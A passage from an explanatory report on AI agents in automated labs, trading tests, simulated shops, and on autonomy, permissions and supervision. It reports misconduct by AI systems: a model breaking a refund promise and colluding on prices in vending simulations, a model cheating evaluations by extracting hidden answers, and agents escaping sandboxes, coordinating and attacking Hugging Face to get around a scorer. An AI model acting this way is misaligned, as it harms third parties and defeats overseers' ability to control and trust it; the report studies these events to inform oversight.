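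Each added letter lowers the share of strands that are complete. A separate test measured a yield of 97.7% per letter. At that yield, about 83% of eight-letter strands would be complete (0.977⁸ ≈ 0.83), compared with about 10% of 100-letter strands. Wu and colleagues say the yield is comparable to earlier results from human experts, but the test used one short, repetitive sequence.

In its longest experiment, AutoDNA stored a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking in 78 strands of eight letters each, then read it back correctly. The cycle took 162.9 hours and used 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps, and people only refilled reagents. At about three and a half hours per byte, the experiment is more impressive as a test of coordination than as a way to store data. The agents reused a synthesis procedure from their earlier work.

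The AutoDNA work appeared in *Nature* on November 4, 2026. 江庆龄 (2026) reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* that the write-and-read cycle in the published version took 11,382 hardware operations and again recovered the stored information.

### Which parts of the work did AI do?

"Autonomous laboratory" can describe very different divisions of labour between people and AI. In the Virtual Lab, agents with different roles held simulated meetings to design nanobodies, small proteins that bind to a target. Some of these nanobodies worked in laboratory tests. But according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a person set the agenda, fixed the tool scripts and ran the validation, so the agents' role ended with the design.

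The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, automates much more of the physical work. Its robots mix powders, bake them and measure the products through the night, while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills, the laboratory stops and alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

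| System | Choosing the question | Designing experiments | Carrying them out | Interpreting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People chose the field, Adam the hypotheses | Adam | Robots | Adam |
| QuEra's laser | People | Claude, with engineers reviewing every step | Claude through MHS, later a fixed script | Claude, with engineers deciding what counted as proof |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | People | GPT-5 chose recipes, people wrote protocols | Robots, with people preparing and loading materials | GPT-5, with people guiding and checking its conclusions |
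| AutoDNA | People | Agents | Robots, with people refilling reagents | Agents, against the user's target |
| A-Lab | People | An agent proposes, people set the direction | Robots, with people fixing faults | An agent, with people verifying |

Adam had the most freedom to choose its own hypotheses, even though it is the oldest system here. People mostly gave the newer ones a number to improve, such as a cost or a yield. This makes results easier to interpret, because the agent only has to check whether the number improved. That check doesn't show whether GPT-5 was right about why certain ingredients helped. Smith and colleagues call its explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

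### Have other laboratories repeated the results?

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, shows why the interpretation of experimental results needs outside checks. In 2023, its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later received a correction. Even if the robots carried out every step properly, that would not settle either question.

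Among these systems, Adam has the clearest confirmation because manual experiments later supported its conclusions about yeast. Such experiments can rule out robot faults, but they are independent replications only if another group does them.

The published evidence for the newer results comes from their developers. QuEra used a separate instrument, and Wu and colleagues compared AutoDNA with manual work, but neither they nor Smith and colleagues report a replication by an outside laboratory. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory set the earlier cost record, called the GPT-5 result "a pretty big deal". His opinion carries weight because he knows the field, but he had not reproduced the result.

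The protein result would be fairly easy to test, because Smith and colleagues published the recipes. Another laboratory could make the old and new mixtures side by side with the same extract and DNA, then repeat the comparison with extract from a different supplier. If the new mixture outperformed the old one only with Ginkgo's extract, much of the improvement would probably be due to the extract. An experiment file like the one Yang and colleagues propose could help the second laboratory follow the same steps, but its staff would still have to prepare the extract.

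## What can AI agents learn from market simulators and trading tools?

AI agents can test a trading plan on past prices and in simulated markets, and carry it out with trading tools. In public tests from 2025 and 2026, agents followed trading rules reliably but showed no lasting ability to beat the market.

A computer can replay years of trading in seconds, but a replay can't show how other traders would have reacted to the agent's orders. If an agent tests thousands of trading strategies, some will look profitable by luck.

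### What happens to the price when an agent buys?

Developers test trading agents in five main ways:

| Test | What the agent deals with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Recorded prices from a past period | Prices don't react to the agent's orders |
| Simulated order book | Programs that play the other traders | The programs may not behave like real traders |
| Simulated business | Simulated customers and suppliers | The customers and suppliers may be unrealistic |
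| Paper trading | Live prices and imaginary money | Prices don't react, and each day happens only once |
| Live trading | Real markets and real money | Each day happens only once, and mistakes cost money |

An order book is the list of offers to buy or sell that are waiting for someone to accept them. Suppose the sellers' side of the book for one stock looks like this:

```
100 shares for sale at $10.00
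100 shares for sale at $10.05
300 shares for sale at $10.20
```

An agent that wants 300 shares immediately has to take the first two offers and a third of the last one. It pays $1,000 + $1,005 + $1,020 = $3,025, or about $10.08 per share. The cheapest remaining offer is now $10.20, so the agent's order has raised the price by 2%, an effect called price impact.

A simple backtest would let the agent buy all 300 shares at the recorded price of $10.00, for $3,000. If the recorded price a minute later was $10.01, the backtest would continue from that price, as though nobody had bought the shares. It leaves out the extra $25 and anything other traders might have done when they saw the price jump.

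*Market replay* is more detailed than a test on prices alone because it also plays back the recorded orders. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) explains that an agent in a replay pays more as it buys up the cheapest offers in the order book, but the orders that follow are still the historical ones, so they don't respond to its trades. This matters little if the agent's orders are small. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares replay with an interactive simulation, in which background trading programs respond to the current price. The simulated market then reacts to the agent, but it's unclear how closely it resembles a real one.

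A backtest can also add an estimate of price impact. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, uses

impact = σ · √(Q/V)

where σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price moves), Q is the size of the order and V is the average number of shares traded per day. If a stock typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of its daily volume costs an extra 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. The estimate corrects the price the agent pays, but not the prices that follow.

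### From a headline to an order

Suppose a company announces unexpectedly high profits. A trading agent might find the announcement with a search tool, fetch the stock's price history, and write a short program to calculate how much of the account to risk. It could then place the order through a tool connected to a broker or a simulator and record the price it paid in its notes.

Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built agents much like this in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*. Each one kept its own files, gave research tasks to other agents with tools, placed orders and chose when to run again. On October 2, one agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 announced a plan to invest its cash at 10:15. It ran again then to place the orders and once more before the market closed to check its holdings.

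The harness influences which assets the agent picks. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied agents that traded about 100 cryptocurrency and similar contracts. At each step, the harness listed the three contracts that had risen most. The agents bought the third-ranked contract 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, which wasn't on the list. Lengthening the list would probably change what the agents bought, even if the model stayed the same.

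### How do agents compare with the market?

Wang gave six models $100,000 each in a backtest of 56 large US stocks. Every fifth trading day, each model received prices, the state of its account and up to three recent headlines per stock, and replied with orders, which the harness executed the next morning. Each order cost 0.05% plus a tenth of the overnight price change and the impact estimate. The benchmark was SPY, a fund that tracks 500 large US companies.

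The model figures below are averages over runs in which the harness hid company names and dates:

| | January 2 to November 11, 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Best model | +8.1% | +1.4% | +25.4% |
| Worst model | −0.6% | −8.4% | +0.9% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |

All six models beat SPY in 2022, but mainly because they held a lot of cash. Without any stock picking, an account split evenly between SPY and Treasury bills (short-term government debt) would have lost only about 9% that year.

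To separate stock picking from this effect, Wang fitted each run's daily returns to

r = α + β·m + style effects + error

where r is the agent's return above that of Treasury bills and m is the same figure for SPY. Beta (β) measures how strongly the account moves with the market, and is about 0.5 for the half-and-half account. The style effects cover leanings towards small companies, growth stocks or recent winners. Alpha (α) is the return left over, which might reflect skill.

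None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. A single run is weak evidence, because a year of returns leaves a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, an agent with a true alpha of 3% a year would need about 23 years of returns for that alpha to equal twice the standard error. The average over all runs is more informative, but it still covers only three market periods.

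Wang also replaced each stock an agent chose with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, while decisions made without skill would average the 50th. Two of the models earned about the same without the headlines (a difference of −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7).

The agents timed the 2020 crash poorly. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had raised that share to only 42%.

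They were much better at following instructions. When told to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, GPT-5.6 Luna reduced its share in stocks by 30 percentage points on average. The rule also reduced its largest loss from a peak by 9.4 points, though it didn't measurably change the return. An agent could therefore help an investor who already has a sound plan, even if it can't devise one.

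The models in this backtest were small or mid-sized and had no tools. Fayaz and colleagues tested newer models with tools, giving each of 200 agents a $100,000 paper account from October 1 to 9, 2026. Together, the accounts gained 0.622%, compared with 1.859% for SPY, and only 35 of the 200 agents beat SPY. The agents earned about $125,000 from SPY shares and lost about $1,000 on everything else. Seven trading days are far too few to judge skill, and many agents held the same stocks, so their results were not independent.

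Barton and colleagues report on 3,505 accounts that users funded with real money. From February 26 to March 18, 2026, AI agents used these accounts to trade 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually start as internet jokes. The median account ended with 49.2% of its starting value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% of its value, so an agent that bought and sold a coin 15 times with its whole account would lose about half its money even if prices never moved.

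High fees can't explain the losses of the group's second fleet, which traded mostly on paper between June and August. By July 26, it had lost $217,000 with a fee of 0.055% per trade, and would have lost $148,000 with no fee. Over four days in August, the agents closed 41% of their trades at a profit, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well human traders usually do. But Barton and colleagues built both systems and had little reason to make them look bad.

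The losses came partly from how the agents managed their positions. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in the first day, yet the agents closed almost half of these at a loss. Selling automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position. But none of the 16 selling rules the group tried made the fleet profitable.

Evidence from 2025 was more mixed. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concluded from live tests that agents can trade profitably and often beat buying and holding. But one agent's return on Tesla stock ranged from −38.72% with GPT-4.1 to +21.91% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which suggests that luck played a large part in the results. In *StockBench* (2025), a backtest over several months, most models struggled to beat buying and holding, though some succeeded. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran for 50 days and found that success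 in one market did not carry over to others.

### Running a simulated business

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep a long task on track. A shop's early decisions affect its stock and cash for months, whereas trading tests consist of many separate bets. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the agent runs a vending machine by ordering goods, setting prices and paying a daily fee.

One early run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how a small mistake can grow. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it couldn't fill the vending machine. Instead of waiting, it concluded the business had failed and sent emails announcing its closure. When the daily fees continued, it reported them as unauthorized charges. The model had the tools to recover, but it kept acting on its false assumption.

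Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs. According to a conference slide by Andon Labs, which developed the test, a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests on the slide (AI Engineer, 2026).

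According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Andon Labs estimates, without basing the figure on people taking the test, that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The best of these models reached roughly 13% of that.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a newer version of the simulation with competing machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, and the models also tried to coordinate prices. Competition changes how much a machine can earn, so this score doesn't show how much the models have improved since Opus 4.6.

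A high balance can also reflect bad business practices. Opus 4.6 promised one customer a refund and then didn't pay it. This saved money in the simulation, which scored only the balance, but a real shop might have lost the customer.

The simulated suppliers add some luck too. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that language models write the suppliers' replies in both versions of Vending-Bench, so the same offer can get a different reply in another run. Its simulation combines negotiation with repeatable supplier costs, so that differences in the final balance depend more on the agent. *AutoVend* (2026) lists other tests in which agents run a supermarket or up to four online stores with a shared warehouse.

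Real shops have been harder to run. Futurism reports that AI agents running a kiosk at a newspaper's offices started with $1,000 and spent it on items including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in sales from seven real vending machines but doesn't say whether they made a profit.

### Why a backtest can look better than it should

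An agent may already have information about the period it is supposed to predict. In July 2020, Kodak's share price rose by as much as 318% in one day after news of a government loan. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses this case to show that a model's training data can contain both the news and the price jump that followed. A model that predicts the jump in a backtest may be recalling it from that data.

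Wang measured such recall by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how particular stocks had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. Recall didn't necessarily lead to better trading, since showing the model the real company names did not improve its forecasts.

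Removing later news from a model's input doesn't remove what the model already learned about that period in training, as *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) explains. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that web search can also leak later information, because it may return a page updated after the backtest date. Developers can hide names and dates, but *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) does not claim that this removes the problem, and suggests testing agents on future data instead.

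An error of a few hours in the timing of news can make a losing trading rule look profitable. Wang tested a rule that bought stocks after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the backtest traded on them before they were published. When it used the correct times and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

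Developers can keep a model's memory of past markets from affecting a test by using only months after its training data ends. But this leaves a short period, often within a single rising market, when almost any agent that holds stocks makes money. A longer test includes falling markets, but also more years covered by the training data.

The choice of stocks can also inflate a result. Wang's 56 companies are among today's largest, so they include recent winners and leave out companies that shrank or failed. Holding all of them would have earned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY. The trend-following rule benefited from the same list, so its 67.4% return is no reason to expect similar returns later.

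Trading costs can make a strategy lose money even when it is based on a real pattern. In one of Wang's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored the tone of headlines, and the scores had a small but statistically significant relation to the next day's returns. However, a strategy based on the scores would have had to replace 82% of its top-ranked stocks every day, and a cost of 0.027% per trade would have eliminated the gain. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found that only 47 of 80 studies of trading agents reported explicit transaction costs.

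### A hundred worthless strategies

A search through trading strategies can pick a lucky winner, just as a search through programs can. Suppose an agent tests 100 strategies, none of which has any real advantage, at the 5% significance level. Each then has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so five pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

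A person who sees only the best result can't tell whether it is a real discovery. The chance of at least one false success passes one half at 14 tests.

Automated testing makes this worse because an agent can write and test strategies faster than a person can examine them. At one strategy a minute, it would test 1,440 in a day, and 72 worthless ones would pass on average. Many of the strategies would probably be variations on the same idea. Similar strategies tend to pass or fail together, so the chance that at least one passes is lower than for independent tests, although the average number that pass is the same.

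One remedy is to make the test stricter as the number of strategies grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 100 strategies has to pass at 5%/100 = 0.05%. The chance of any false success then falls to about 4.9%. However, a strategy with a small but real advantage will often fail too. The correction also requires a full count, so the harness should record every test, including those the agent abandoned.

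Held-out tests also help, if each winning strategy is tested only once on the new data. On average, only 0.25 of the five false winners would pass a second test at the 5% level. But if the agent sees the result, changes the strategy and tries again on the same data, the second test becomes part of the search. The new data should also come from after the model's training period.

Barton and colleagues learned some of this from their own mistakes, having retracted three earlier results. In one analysis, they recalculated a p-value (the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect) as data came in. It went from 0.0067 to 0.19 to 0.0277, so their conclusion would have depended on when they stopped. They also found that agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart, so a smaller difference between two sets of instructions could easily be luck.

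These corrections account only for luck. A strategy that uses tomorrow's news or ignores trading costs can still pass a strict significance test. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) therefore uses programs to check the data and the backtest that an agent builds, and fails any run that uses information from after the decision date.

### Does any public evidence show lasting profit?

None of these tests shows that an AI agent can keep beating the market after costs. Some agents did well for a while, but the live tests lasted days to months, and agents showed no reliable skill in the longer backtests.

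Private firms may get better results than Wang's agents, which had only public prices and news, because a firm might also have its own data, a strategy it has already tested or faster news. In 2026, ten large US stocks moved by an average of 0.40% in the direction of earnings news within about an hour. An agent that traded after that hour made no measurable gain. Trading within minutes did not produce a measurable gain either, though the minute-by-minute data were limited and a faster agent might do better.

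A firm with a profitable strategy has good reason to keep it secret, since competitors who copied it would push prices against it. Firms whose agents lose money have little reason to publish either, so we can infer little from the lack of public evidence about what private agents earn. When a firm does advertise a successful agent, it may have picked the best of many. An audited record of all the firm's agents, including any it shut down, over several years and at least one falling market would be more convincing. It would need to show returns after costs and how much of those returns came from simply holding the market.

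## How much autonomy does access to tools give?

Tools determine what an AI agent can access, but they don't by themselves make it autonomous. How long an agent works without a person also depends on how reliably the model gets each step right and how people have set up the harness. In late 2026, the best models could finish some tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. In everyday coding at the start of that year, an agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped.

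### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do, and permission is what its harness, accounts and sandbox allow it to do. Autonomy is how much consequential work it does without a person directing or approving the steps.

A system can have capability, permission or autonomy with little of the other two. For example, a model may have the capability to write a correct command to delete a customer database, but if its account can only read the database and a person reviews every command, it has neither the permission nor the autonomy to delete anything. A company might also give a weak model the administrator password to a server but require approval for each command. That model has broad permission, but it may not know how to do anything useful with it and can't act alone.

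AI systems often act autonomously with limited capabilities and permissions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated almost a million tool calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Routine checks of whether a computer system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Nobody supervised these checks, but the work was simple and a mistake would have done little harm.

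Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, also separates autonomy from tools. Tools define an agent's action space, the set of actions it can take, while its configuration determines its autonomy. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action, but a user can change a setting so that the same model, with the same tools, carries out many steps from a single prompt.

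An agent can also have wider permissions than its list of tools shows, for example when someone has left a trading password in its sandbox. Stein gives the example of Google Drive, which ChatGPT could reach through a dedicated tool or through a browser with the user's login. Removing the dedicated tool doesn't withdraw access if the browser stays logged in. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains that MCP servers on a user's own computer run with the permissions of the user's account. A server installed to read one folder may therefore be able to open every file that the user can.

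### Why small errors limit long tasks

Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Now suppose the agent runs its work after each step, and this catches and repairs 90% of its errors. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of success becomes

0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 90%

The model's first attempts are no better than before, but the agent can now do much longer tasks. If e is the error rate per step after repairs, the chance of success falls to one half after

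n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e)

steps. That is about 34 steps at an error rate of 2% and about 346 at 0.2%. Tools that let an agent test its work can therefore lengthen the time it works unsupervised, even if they add nothing to what it can do in a single step.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed early on that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

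The calculation assumes that repairs always work and that errors are independent. If one repair in five fails, the agent removes only 72% of its errors, and its chance of success drops from 90% to about 76%. An agent that runs its work also tends to miss silent errors, such as the wrong gas speed in the graphene study.

Independence is an even weaker assumption. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent based on GPT-5 attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only cause of failure, tasks of similar length would have had similar success rates. Many of the failed tasks probably required something the agent couldn't do at all, so catching more slips would not have helped with those.

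### How long are the tasks that agents can complete?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

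A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, not to how long the agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

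Cheating made the measurements even less reliable. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. If cheated runs count as successes, the horizon partly measures skill at exploiting the scorer, but if they count as failures, it may be too low, because the model might have been able to do the tasks without cheating.

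On November 20, METR published new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a report by The Information, summarized in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

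The models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from real workplaces suggest much shorter horizons. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, so their 50% horizon on this work is probably a few hours at most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from similar company data that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do on real research tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from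 the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

These results don't contradict METR's, because the tasks differ. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have an answer that a program can check. Real work often depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and what other people want. A time horizon of a working week is good evidence that a model can finish a long, well-specified programming job, but weak evidence that a company could let it work unsupervised for a week.

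### Which tools do people publish and install?

The best evidence on which tools agents can use comes from Stein's census for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, which developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that only read information, those that analyse it, and those that take actions. Human reviewers agreed with this sorting in 81% of the cases they checked.

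| | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers built with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary for general readers, gives slightly different numbers from the full paper. Action tools start at 24% in the summary, whereas the full paper consistently gives 27%. The summary has payment servers rising from 46 to over 1,200, but its count ends a month earlier than the full paper's.

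Much of the shift towards action tools came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. This makes the census less informative about what agents do, because an agent can use the same browser to read the news or to move money out of a bank account. More specialised tools, such as one that transfers cryptocurrency, have an obvious purpose.

Action tools made up only 36% of the published tools, and a published tool may never be used. Stein could match download records to just 3,854 of the servers, and downloads are a poor measure of use because they count installations rather than calls. A developer's test machine that reinstalls a server every night adds about 30 downloads a month even if no agent calls the server's tools. A server that runs remotely might handle thousands of calls without being downloaded.

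The 65% also rests on counting each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If eight of a server's ten tools are action tools, a download adds eight to the action count even if the agent only ever calls the other two. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

Stein counted a new server as AI-assisted if its public records contained a trace of a coding agent, such as a co-author credit or a settings file. A person may still have chosen what to build and checked the result, so AISI's conclusion that human developers no longer limit the creation of tools goes further than the evidence. But the count misses AI help that left no trace and tools that agents write for themselves during a task. Stein expects this way of monitoring to stop working if such tools become the norm.

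*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, compares 696,291 tools with the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. Cohere collected the tools from seven public directories in May 2026. Only 2.6% of them, or about 18,000, could carry out a whole task. For 419 of the 923 occupations, Cohere found no such tools.

The low share is partly a result of the test, which excluded any tool that handles one step of a process while a person coordinates the rest. An agent can do some of that coordinating. For example, an agent might process a whole invoice using one tool to read it, another to check it against the order and a third to pay it, though no single tool does the whole job. Cohere calls 2.6% a minimum, because companies don't publish the tools they build for their own systems.

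The two studies are compatible. Stein shows that developers increasingly install tools that let agents change things, and Cohere shows that few of the published tools replace a complete piece of human work. Neither study measures how often agents use the tools or whether a person approves the calls.

### How often do people approve or interrupt agents?

Anthropic's study from February 2026 has the most direct data on supervision. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

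Anthropic interprets this as a difference in how people supervise, with new users checking each action beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interrupting more often doesn't show that users catch the mistakes that matter. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, but they also did so because Claude was slow or doing too much.

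Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They lengthened smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. But users may have had good reasons to hold back, such as having to check the work anyway.

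Anthropic looked at 998,481 individual tool calls by its customers' agents outside Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible.

People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, probably in part because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds. All these figures come from one company's traffic and rely on Claude's classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the work later.

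A person may also approve an action without reading it carefully. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic figures reported by Resilient Cyber. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may well be harmless, but people who approve nearly every request can easily start doing so out of habit.

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which an automatic check replaces most of these decisions. The software developer Simon Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that auto mode would still have let the action through in 11% of cases. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or document it reads.

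### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models behind the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model played the main part.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. On July 8, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on exercises that required them to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code. Each agent was meant to work alone in its own sandbox. Mistakes in the test made some exercises impossible, and many agents given one of these started looking for ways to cheat.

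The sandboxes all shared an internal service, through which agents noticed traces of one another and set up a message board. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by July 13. They divided the work, and one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

The agents seem to have attacked another company mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the secret codes, but their written reasoning assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked the company to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway.

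Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had used the same internal service to communicate in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them.

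METR's account is independent, but it relies on data that OpenAI supplied. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They delegated much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The main events are well supported, but the counts are estimates.

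In this incident, the agents had capability and autonomy but not permission. They could find security flaws, and they worked for days without anyone directing them. OpenAI had not allowed them to contact each other, let alone attack another company. The lack of permission stopped them only where software enforced the restriction.

The number of agents also mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. With 20,000 agents working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

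1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

In July the agents soon stopped being independent, because any agent could post its discoveries on the message board for the others.

The incident shows that a leading AI company can believe its agents are isolated when they aren't. We can't infer from it how often an agent doing ordinary work, such as booking flights or cleaning data, would try to leave its sandbox. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, the exercises called for hacking, and some could not be solved honestly.

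### Permissions, approval, sandboxes and logs

A company that uses an agent to pay invoices can limit it to reading invoices and paying approved suppliers, up to $500 each. The bank or the harness has to enforce those limits, because a mistake by the model or a hidden message in an invoice could override them if they appear only in the agent's instructions. In MCP, the application that connects the model to its tools enforces the security and consent rules, according to *AgentBound* (2025).

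Limits like these work best for narrow tools. A payment tool can reject any amount over $500, but a browser with access to the bank's website has no built-in limit of this kind. Stein suggests that permissions for general-purpose tools could depend on what the agent is doing with them, and that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate large transfers. The settings also need protection. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems includes changing an agent's configuration. An agent that can edit its own settings file could also give itself more permissions.

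Requiring approval adds a person's judgment, but people have limited attention. The company in the example might let the agent pay small, familiar bills without approval but have it ask a manager about new suppliers or changed bank details. The manager would then see a few requests a day instead of hundreds and have time to compare each one with the original invoice.

A sandbox limits the damage when the other measures fail, but its boundary includes every service that the code inside it can reach. OpenAI's agents needed the shared internal service for routine work, and it was not designed to keep its users apart. Each sandbox could therefore look secure on its own while the service connected them all. Giving each group of agents a separate copy of such a service would reduce this risk. Keeping valuable passwords and access tokens off any system the agents might reach would also limit what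 an escaped agent could do.

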